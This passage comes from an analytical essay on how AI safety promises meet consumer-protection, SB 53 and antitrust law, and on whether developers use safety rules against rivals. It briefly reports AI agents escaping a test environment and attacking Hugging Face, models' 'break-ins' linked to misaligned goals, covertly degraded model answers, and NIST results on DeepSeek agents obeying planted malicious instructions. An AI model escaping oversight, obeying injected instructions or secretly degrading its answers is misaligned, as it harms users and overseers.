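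B has to prove that A's claim was false, whereas the FTC could act if A had no good evidence that it was true. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, explains that the agency's policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The agency defines deception as a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.

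The agency can also challenge a practice as unfair without showing that anyone made a false statement. It must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Speculative harm isn't enough, so the unfairness standard is a poor fit for fears that some future model will cause a catastrophe. It better suits a case in which an AI agent has already published customers' pictures.

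The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as the agency confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The agency would need the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

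The investigation may also affect outside evaluators. According to Brinsa, the FTC plans to request information from METR, and Curi's source expected demands to go to third-party organisations. Such demands could give a regulator evidence an evaluator had agreed to keep unpublished, and might make companies more careful about what they let evaluators see.

### The Midas Project's charge against OpenAI

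In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. This was the clearest attempt so far to base a legal charge on a developer's published safety policy.

The charge rests on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier called for particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier for any of the dangers.

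OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. OpenAI did publish evaluations and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, so the missing tier number for that danger may be little more than a labelling failure. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the older document can't substitute for the newer one there. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that same summer.

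OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. That could answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but SB 53 would still have required a published summary of its assessments. The Attorney General, unlike The Midas Project or a competitor, could ask OpenAI for its internal records and settle the point fairly quickly.

The penalty would be small, at most $3 million for three violations. If OpenAI lost, its easiest response might be to remove the tiers from the framework and publish a justification.

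A nonprofit made this accusation, rather than one of OpenAI's competitors. Anyone could have made it by reading a framework and three system cards, and the competitors have staff whose job is to read such documents.

### Suits by states and nonprofits

State attorneys general have mostly focused on harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, in June 2026, accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

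Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports claims under state consumer-protection laws that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while it did these things. "Safe" is a vaguer claim than "tested before release", so the states will probably need to tie it to particular statements and harms.

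OpenAI replied that it had protections for young users that "many other AI products lack" and that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That August, after agreeing to new child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, Meta had likewise quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that a regulator has forced to act has a good reason to start policing its rivals, since they would otherwise avoid the costs it now has to pay.

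After the attack on Hugging Face, legal claims dealt more closely with the promises frontier developers make. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over its lack of oversight, after a group of states had written to the company (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

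This is close to the hypothetical case of Company A, with a state in place of a rival. A developer gave a public assurance about how it tests its models, and events may show that the assurance was untrue. Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The heading of the complaint doesn't cite SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

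Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed with Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asks a judge to halt development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. By mid-November, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

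The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements about danger. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. If such statements help plaintiffs win, companies' lawyers will want executives to make fewer of them, and competitors and the public would then learn less about what developers believe.

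The plaintiffs first have to show that they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which since 2004 has required private parties to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it objects to, so the nonprofits have a reasonable argument. A competitor could more easily point to lost sales. It might also argue that breaking SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the older law, though the companies would reply that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General.

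### Whether a developer has sued a rival over safety

None of these actions came from a competitor, and there is no well-known case of a developer suing or formally reporting a rival for breaking a safety promise. A company could still have tipped off a regulator in confidence without it becoming public.

AI developers are willing to sue each other. Elon Musk's xAI has accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets and, in a separate case, accused OpenAI and Apple of harming competition. The suit closest to a safety complaint is one that Musk first filed in 2024 and xAI later joined. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission as a nonprofit. That mission was a promise about whom the company would serve, and Musk sued partly as a founder and donor, so the suit differs from a complaint that a competitor skipped its safety tests.

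The suit still helped others put pressure on OpenAI. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* cites the suit's claims in urging California's attorney general to investigate the company's nonprofit status. One of those claims was that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. A rival's lawsuit can therefore give people with no commercial interest material to use, whether or not the rival wins.

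A private individual, who wrote *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* for Scientific American, also asked a federal court in Hawaii to hold OpenAI to safety standards it had publicly endorsed.

Companies in other industries have gone to court over a competitor's compliance, as truck makers did when regulators let a rival pay penalties on engines that missed an emissions limit. AI developers may have held back because such a case would expose their own records, and a model could be obsolete before a judge decided whether its developer had tested it. Many of the developers' promises also appear in policies and pledges, where it is less clear that they count as advertising.

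### When criticism becomes a boycott

Antitrust law allows a company to criticise a rival as long as the criticism is true. A company that makes a false accusation could face a Lanham Act claim. A company can also usually decide on its own to stop sharing research with a competitor it considers careless.

When several companies agree to act together, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to cut off another business may be an illegal boycott. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), judges are most likely to condemn a boycott without a detailed inquiry if the companies involved have market power or control something the target needs to compete. Otherwise, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

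Suppose that a new developer releases a powerful model without a system card:

- If Anthropic alone refuses to run joint tests with it, that is ordinarily lawful.
- If five developers agree on what a good card contains and publish the standard, leaving each company to decide what to do about it, the risk is fairly low.
- If the five also agree with the main cloud providers that nobody will sell the newcomer computing power until it publishes a card, they may have organised an illegal boycott.

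Only the third option is likely to slow the newcomer much. In the race model of Han and colleagues, a sanction has to take away the speed a developer gained by cutting corners, and a handful of companies could do that by controlling computing power. Antitrust law therefore places the strictest limits on the joint sanctions that would work best.

Such an arrangement may be illegal even if its aims are good. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. It sent shoppers to inspect stores, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, objecting to a private body making rules for an industry and punishing those who broke them. It rejected the guild's defense that copying was itself wrongful. In 1978 the Court also rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban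 on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies can't defend an agreement simply by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, though a court can still consider safety when it weighs the benefits of, say, a technical standard.

Antitrust law gives developers more freedom to act together when they address the government. Companies may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt a competitor, and the protection also covers genuine complaints to regulators. Five developers could jointly ask California to enforce SB 53 against a sixth, and they would face much less legal risk than if they punished it themselves.

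### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an unlawful agreement between competitors. Under this theory, customers pay for a product that would have improved faster if the companies had competed properly.

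Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the subscribers need more than similar statements. They have to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, because competitors often act alike for their own reasons. The companies can say that each leader was giving an opinion or asking governments to act. The subscribers may answer that several leaders said they would slow down if the others did, which somewhat resembles an offer. They would still have to show that the companies accepted it and that customers were harmed.

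Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, and Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about testing and sharing information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver, and sharing information about dangers is unlikely to create much antitrust risk if the companies keep prices and product plans out of it. Amodei is right about agreements to delay training or releases, which are riskier because competitors would be agreeing to supply less. A company that delays its own training run without such an agreement doesn't face this risk.

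A promise from the administration not to prosecute would only partly protect developers. Private plaintiffs can sue under the antitrust laws and recover three times their losses, and states can sue too. Only Congress could reliably remove that risk.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed plan. That seems a sensible first step for a joint safety standard. It would give companies less reassurance about an agreement to pause, because they would be giving up far more and would also need protection from private suits.

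### Anthropic's limits on building rival models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less useful for developing competing frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Ball was challenging Anthropic's credibility more than accusing it of breaking antitrust law.

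Anthropic has since changed the passage in its system card, but Willison (2026) quotes the original. If a user asked for help with work such as the infrastructure for training large models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal workings. Users wouldn't be able to see this, although Anthropic's other new safeguards, such as those on hacking and biology, were visible. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

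Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic backed down the next day. It apologised and told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

The revised text in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, keeps the restriction but no longer hides it from users. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason unless they have turned on automatic model switching. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It adds that its terms of service already banned using Claude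 to develop competing models, and that the restriction holds back those most willing to break them.

The secrecy was probably a bigger legal problem than the restriction. A customer who pays for a model and receives a deliberately weakened answer, when the only notice is a passage in a 319-page document, might well complain of deception. An antitrust case would be harder, because a single company can generally choose what it sells to competitors unless it has monopoly power or is trying to obtain it, and Anthropic had several close rivals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate even if the motive was partly competitive, but thought hiding it was the serious mistake.

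Ball's suspicion is harder to dismiss as a matter of policy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while denying that use to others. The safeguard also applies based on what a customer is building, regardless of how carefully the customer works. A developer with a strict safety framework and outside evaluators gets the same refusal as one with neither, so the restriction gives nobody a reason to be more careful. If weak safeguards at other developers are the main concern, Anthropic could offer access to those that meet a published standard. It already lets vetted users use some of the model's restricted biology abilities.

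## Whether safety rules are used to raise rivals' costs

Critics of the laws that AI developers support often share Dean Ball's suspicion that talk of safety is a cover for monopoly. They usually call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that has come to serve the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public. The charge draws on three ideas from economics.

### Why a company might want regulation

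The economist George Stigler argued in 1971, in *The theory of economic regulation*, that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market, for instance through licensing, because a cash subsidy would attract newcomers who share it. In American trucking, for example, firms filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they carried grew.

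Stigler also studied limits on the size and weight of trucks, which served a public purpose because trucks can damage roads. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, and railways, which were losing business to trucks, helped shape them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found stricter limits on four-wheel trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks therefore threatened the railways most. But states also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better and where more farmers owned trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states, so both the railways' interest and the condition of the roads seem to have influenced the limits.

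Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A ProMarket reassessment fifty years later criticizes him for overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a milder view than Stigler, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He thinks rules that make people safer on balance can still weaken competition. For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford it more easily than a small one.

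Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a single firm does better to raise a competitor's costs than to sell below cost to drive it out. Selling below cost loses the firm money until the competitor gives up, while raising the competitor's costs can be profitable even if it stays in business. A regulation can have this effect if it is cheap for its sponsor to satisfy and expensive for others. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to rules that special interests seek and found that under certain conditions even the disadvantaged firms gain. That could happen if prices rise by more than costs, in which case customers pay.

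Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such firms benefit from sincere allies. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the two groups never had to cooperate. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI, casting safety advocates as Baptists and the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest too. A company like Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger, whereas in Yandle's example they were separate groups.

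### A worked example

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $10 million a year on tests, reports and audits. (All figures here are invented.) That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company would have a good commercial reason to support the law, since it might drive small competitors out of the market.

Under SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the small company pays nothing. The cost is highest relative to revenue for a developer that has just reached the threshold, for which $10 million is 2% of revenue. Such a company might be a more serious competitor than a start-up, but 2% is far less than 20%. The threshold therefore greatly weakens the charge that the law keeps newcomers out.

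It does nothing about competition between giants. Suppose that a stricter law requires $100 million of safety work a year, and that two developers with $10 billion in revenue start from different positions:

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety work before the law | $90 million | $10 million |
| Safety work after the law | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extra cost of the law | $10 million | $90 million |

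A can truthfully say that the law costs it money, but it costs B nine times as much. Whether A gains overall depends on how B responds. B's compliance cost is fixed, so it doesn't make serving one more customer more expensive, and B has no immediate reason to raise its prices. But B may have to delay its next model while it builds a testing team. If the delay shifts 1% of B's revenue to A, A receives $100 million. If A keeps half of that as profit, it gains $50 million for the $10 million it spent complying with the law.

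Before the law took effect, B was saving $80 million a year by doing less safety work than A. A's supporters would describe the loss of that saving as leveling the playing field, and its critics would describe it as raising a rival's costs. They disagree about whether the safety work is worth having. If it prevents accidents, B was saving money by putting the public at risk, but if it is mostly paperwork, the law has given A an advantage without benefiting the public.

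### Sacks, Clark and LeCun

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

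Clark said the attack puzzled him because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. He said Anthropic had learned from working with start-ups that simple rules would help start-ups too, especially with a threshold to protect small companies. A week later, Dario Amodei said in a longer statement that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard.

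The threshold is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, at least for SB 53. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence over the states. Colorado, for example, had passed a law in 2024 on discrimination by AI systems, a subject well outside Anthropic's campaign. But neither Clark nor Amodei ruled out the possibility that SB 53 would burden other large developers more than Anthropic, which already published documents similar to those the law requires.

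In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. When Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun said they were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" in order to regulate open-source models out of existence. He meant open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, run and alter.

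LeCun had a point about the evidence, since security specialists also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check. But the hackers had used Claude, whose weights are not public, so the report was a poor argument against open-weight models in particular. It also drew attention to the misuse of Anthropic's own product. Anthropic does not seem to have answered LeCun directly.

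LeCun's employer also had a stake, because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on LessWrong, gives a name to the tactic in which an industry cries "capture" to block regulation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Their examples included earlier remarks by LeCun and Andreessen.

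### Warnings about cheap Chinese models

The argument over open weights became more commercial in 2026. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones, even before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models.

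Amodei argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. That is true whoever says it, but supporters of open weights see it as an advantage, because no single company can control who uses the model. Sacks said that closer scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture, and others repeated the charge through the autumn. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reported that critics thought the safety campaign was designed to sideline American companies that favour open models. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the big American developers were warning of danger just as Chinese models were eroding their commercial lead.

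The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, long before Chinese models threatened Anthropic's sales. But a company can hold a belief for years and press it harder once doing so becomes profitable. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos model at exploiting security flaws. Officials need to know this if it is true, but the claim would also make a competitor's cheap model look dangerous.

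OpenAI denies that it wants to exclude open models. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness", but that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. OpenAI, which has an open model of its own, has also warned against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in opposing distillation, because a developer can use it to build a comparable model at lower cost. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers would lose access to Chinese models, which they can study and modify more freely than closed ones.

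Defenders of open weights have interests too. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in August that called distillation a widely used technique and asked for targeted action against unlawful copying rather than sweeping restrictions. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, wrote in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that "everyone in this fight is self-interested." It argued that most companies buy models or build on them, so they want models to be cheap and easy to replace, while for a few frontier developers the model is the product. The firm also doubted that OpenAI was sincere in endorsing an open-weight letter associated with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, because a public endorsement requires little sacrifice.

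### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Most research on AI companies' influence points to a different danger from the one Sacks described. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with specialists in government, universities and civil society, mainly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy, asked which mattered in AI, and coded the answers.

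Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of these doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had yet to make much money from their products, so they had no reason to seek protection. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with the billion-dollar cost of training runs. The third, a former congressional staff member, said that a large company may want lawmakers to codify what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while competitors have to reach the same level, which is almost exactly the case of Company A.

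Interviewees most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academics (10). Agenda-setting includes persuading officials to treat a company's own practice as the natural standard, and one interviewee cited the voluntary safety commitments as an example. Something close to this happened with SB 53.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked about harmful influence, so the study can't show how often companies improve a law. The study is also nearly three years old, and Anthropic's share offering has since refuted the argument that developers have no business worth protecting. Still, most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and the researchers warned against assuming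 that they had.

Two studies from 2026 used documents instead of interviews. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defined 27 patterns of corporate capture and counted 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The most common were narratives that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. These are counts of what writers reported, so they don't measure how far the companies succeeded.

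*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI to see whether businesses gained influence by giving officials more technical evidence than anyone else. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. It did not cover private meetings or measure how the evidence affected the final rules.

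*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially open to regulatory capture because lawmakers need expertise, and dominant companies supply much of it. Both could be right, because a company that helps officials understand AI can use its position to weaken a law more easily than to design one that hurts a particular rival.

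### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of its draft federal bill and listed nine things that made him wonder what the company really was. On 21 October 2026, Amodei replied with nine Anthropic decisions from the past year that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety. Amodei also remarked, as Mowshowitz notes, that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

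The next table is based on that suggestion. The first column summarises Amodei's list. The other two combine his explanations with inference about how each decision could have hurt and helped the company.

| Decision | What it could have cost Anthropic | How it could have helped Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political goodwill, and new legal duties | Rivals had more to change |
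| Strict safeguards on biology | Customers whose legitimate questions the model refuses | Less risk of a disaster involving Claude |
| Holding back Mythos-class models from February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | A reputation for having powerful models and for care |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Goodwill among opponents of regulation | Its proposals would bind rivals too |
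| A dispute with the Department of War over military use of its models | Government business | Appeal to staff and customers who share its concerns |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Goodwill among chip makers | Fewer chips for Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Sales | Less help for Chinese rivals |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time, and material for critics | Trust among customers and officials |
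| Giving a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | The value of the stock | Goodwill before its share offering |

Supporting state laws, proposing federal ones and backing export controls could all raise rivals' costs. Export controls are the clearest case, since they are meant to make it harder for Chinese developers to get advanced chips. The biological safeguards and the Mythos delay don't fit that explanation, because they restricted only Anthropic. Constantin reports that Amodei claims rivals sometimes use the safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. A company that cared only about its reputation might still have adopted them, but it could probably have earned a good reputation while giving up less.

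Calvin's first four items are about speed: an in-house team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on automating Anthropic's own research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call to pace AI development. They are evidence that Anthropic is racing, as its stated strategy requires, but not that it uses safety rules against rivals.

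The next two items were the dropped commitment to pause and the weaker compliance document. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better: a letter to Congress, since walked back, that attributed Claude's break-ins to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals; the comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord; and the draft bill. The two policy changes, and the parts of the bill that would override state law, give Anthropic more freedom. They fit the fear of weak regulation that Wei and colleagues heard from their interviewees better than they fit Sacks's charge.

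Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's, but a four-month delay and $500 billion of computing power can't be measured on a common scale, so counting items settles little. It is more useful to compare what Anthropic and OpenAI would do if they were sincere with what they would do if they mainly wanted to burden competitors.

### Five tests of motive

**Does the sponsor bear real costs?** Both companies bear real costs, but so did Company A in the worked example, and it still profited. Costs that no rival has to share are better evidence. Anthropic held back Mythos, and Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI bore the same kind of cost when it paused training over Astra.

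**Would the developer accept a stricter rule?** OpenAI has sometimes done so, as with the Illinois audits and its proposed amendment to SB 53, but it resisted going further in Massachusetts. On 21 July 2026 it endorsed a bill there without the independent tests and civil penalties in the version that Anthropic supported, Axios reported. Anthropic's support for the stricter version counts in its favour, although it had already done more of the required work. Its earlier record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's lawmakers to soften SB 1047 and then gave the amended bill only qualified support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that measures such as transparency laws were not enough, but had "felt like all that was possible".

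The leaked federal bill complicates this defence. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that by circulating a bill, a company tells Congress what it will settle for. A company that wanted the strictest rule it could get would probably have started with a more demanding draft.

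The main laws that the two companies support largely exempt small firms. This is weaker evidence of the companies' generosity than it seems, because they did not set the thresholds alone. Lawmakers raised those in SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents. Small firms were similarly favored in 1959, when the government handed out quotas for imported oil. The smallest refineries received 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, which Stigler attributed to the political influence of small firms.

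Many independent experts also want transparency rules and outside audits. Charlie Bullock, for example, praised the FRONTIER Act, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly worried about rules that were too weak. Restrictions on open-weight models have much less support outside the companies that keep their weights closed, and they would take away tools that researchers such as Venkatasubramanian depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore deserve more suspicion when they warn about open weights than when they ask for audits.

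One test of whether a company supports safety rules to hurt its rivals is whether its position changes with its interests. Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, with many more competitors close behind, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI has also stopped supporting export controls, according to Mowshowitz, while Anthropic still backs them. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if rivals did not, when keeping it could have made the company fall behind the frontier. Both companies can argue that circumstances changed as well as their interests. In Altman's case, these included a new administration hostile to regulation.

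Sacks's charge of fear-mongering also conflicts with what other critics say. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei plays down the danger. Soares says that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject, and that the closest he came to an answer was saying the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone trying to frighten Congress into regulating would have used the question to do so, though Amodei had a reason to sound reassuring because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

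OpenAI's record looks more like an attempt to keep regulation light and uniform than an attempt to burden its competitors. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It has accepted some burdens that only a company worried about AI's dangers, or very protective of its reputation, would accept. But the laws it favours also tend to suit a developer that has already done much of the work they require. Concern about safety and commercial self-interest would lead to different behaviour only when safety and profit conflict, and Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment is the most important such case so far.

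### Why a self-interested company can still be right

An accusation can be true even if the accuser gains from it. American developers profit if customers distrust DeepSeek, but the US government's standards institute, NIST, has tested DeepSeek's models. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, AI agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model that NIST tested were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

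DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat NIST's tests of its models. A sceptic therefore doesn't have to trust NIST, which is part of an American government that also competes with China. The results cover only particular versions of DeepSeek's models, so they don't justify a rule against every Chinese or open-weight model. Motive matters more when nobody else can check a claim, so the missing technical detail in Anthropic's report on the Chinese hackers was a weakness, even if everything in the report was true.

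Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a law is a case of capture only if industry influenced it and the outcome goes against the public interest. Proof that Anthropic expected to profit from SB 53 would establish only the influence. A critic would still have to show that the public is worse off, for example because the reports are useless or because customers pay more for no added safety. Likewise, no one can tell from the bootleggers' profits or the Baptists' sincerity whether closing bars on Sundays reduced drunkenness.

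A sponsor's interests still help show which parts of a law to read most closely. Most of the argument over SB 53 has been about its revenue threshold, which mainly protects small companies. The provision that lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds deserves at least as much suspicion. It suits Anthropic, OpenAI and every other large developer equally well, so none of them has a competitive reason to complain about it.

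## How rivals have policed each other in other industries

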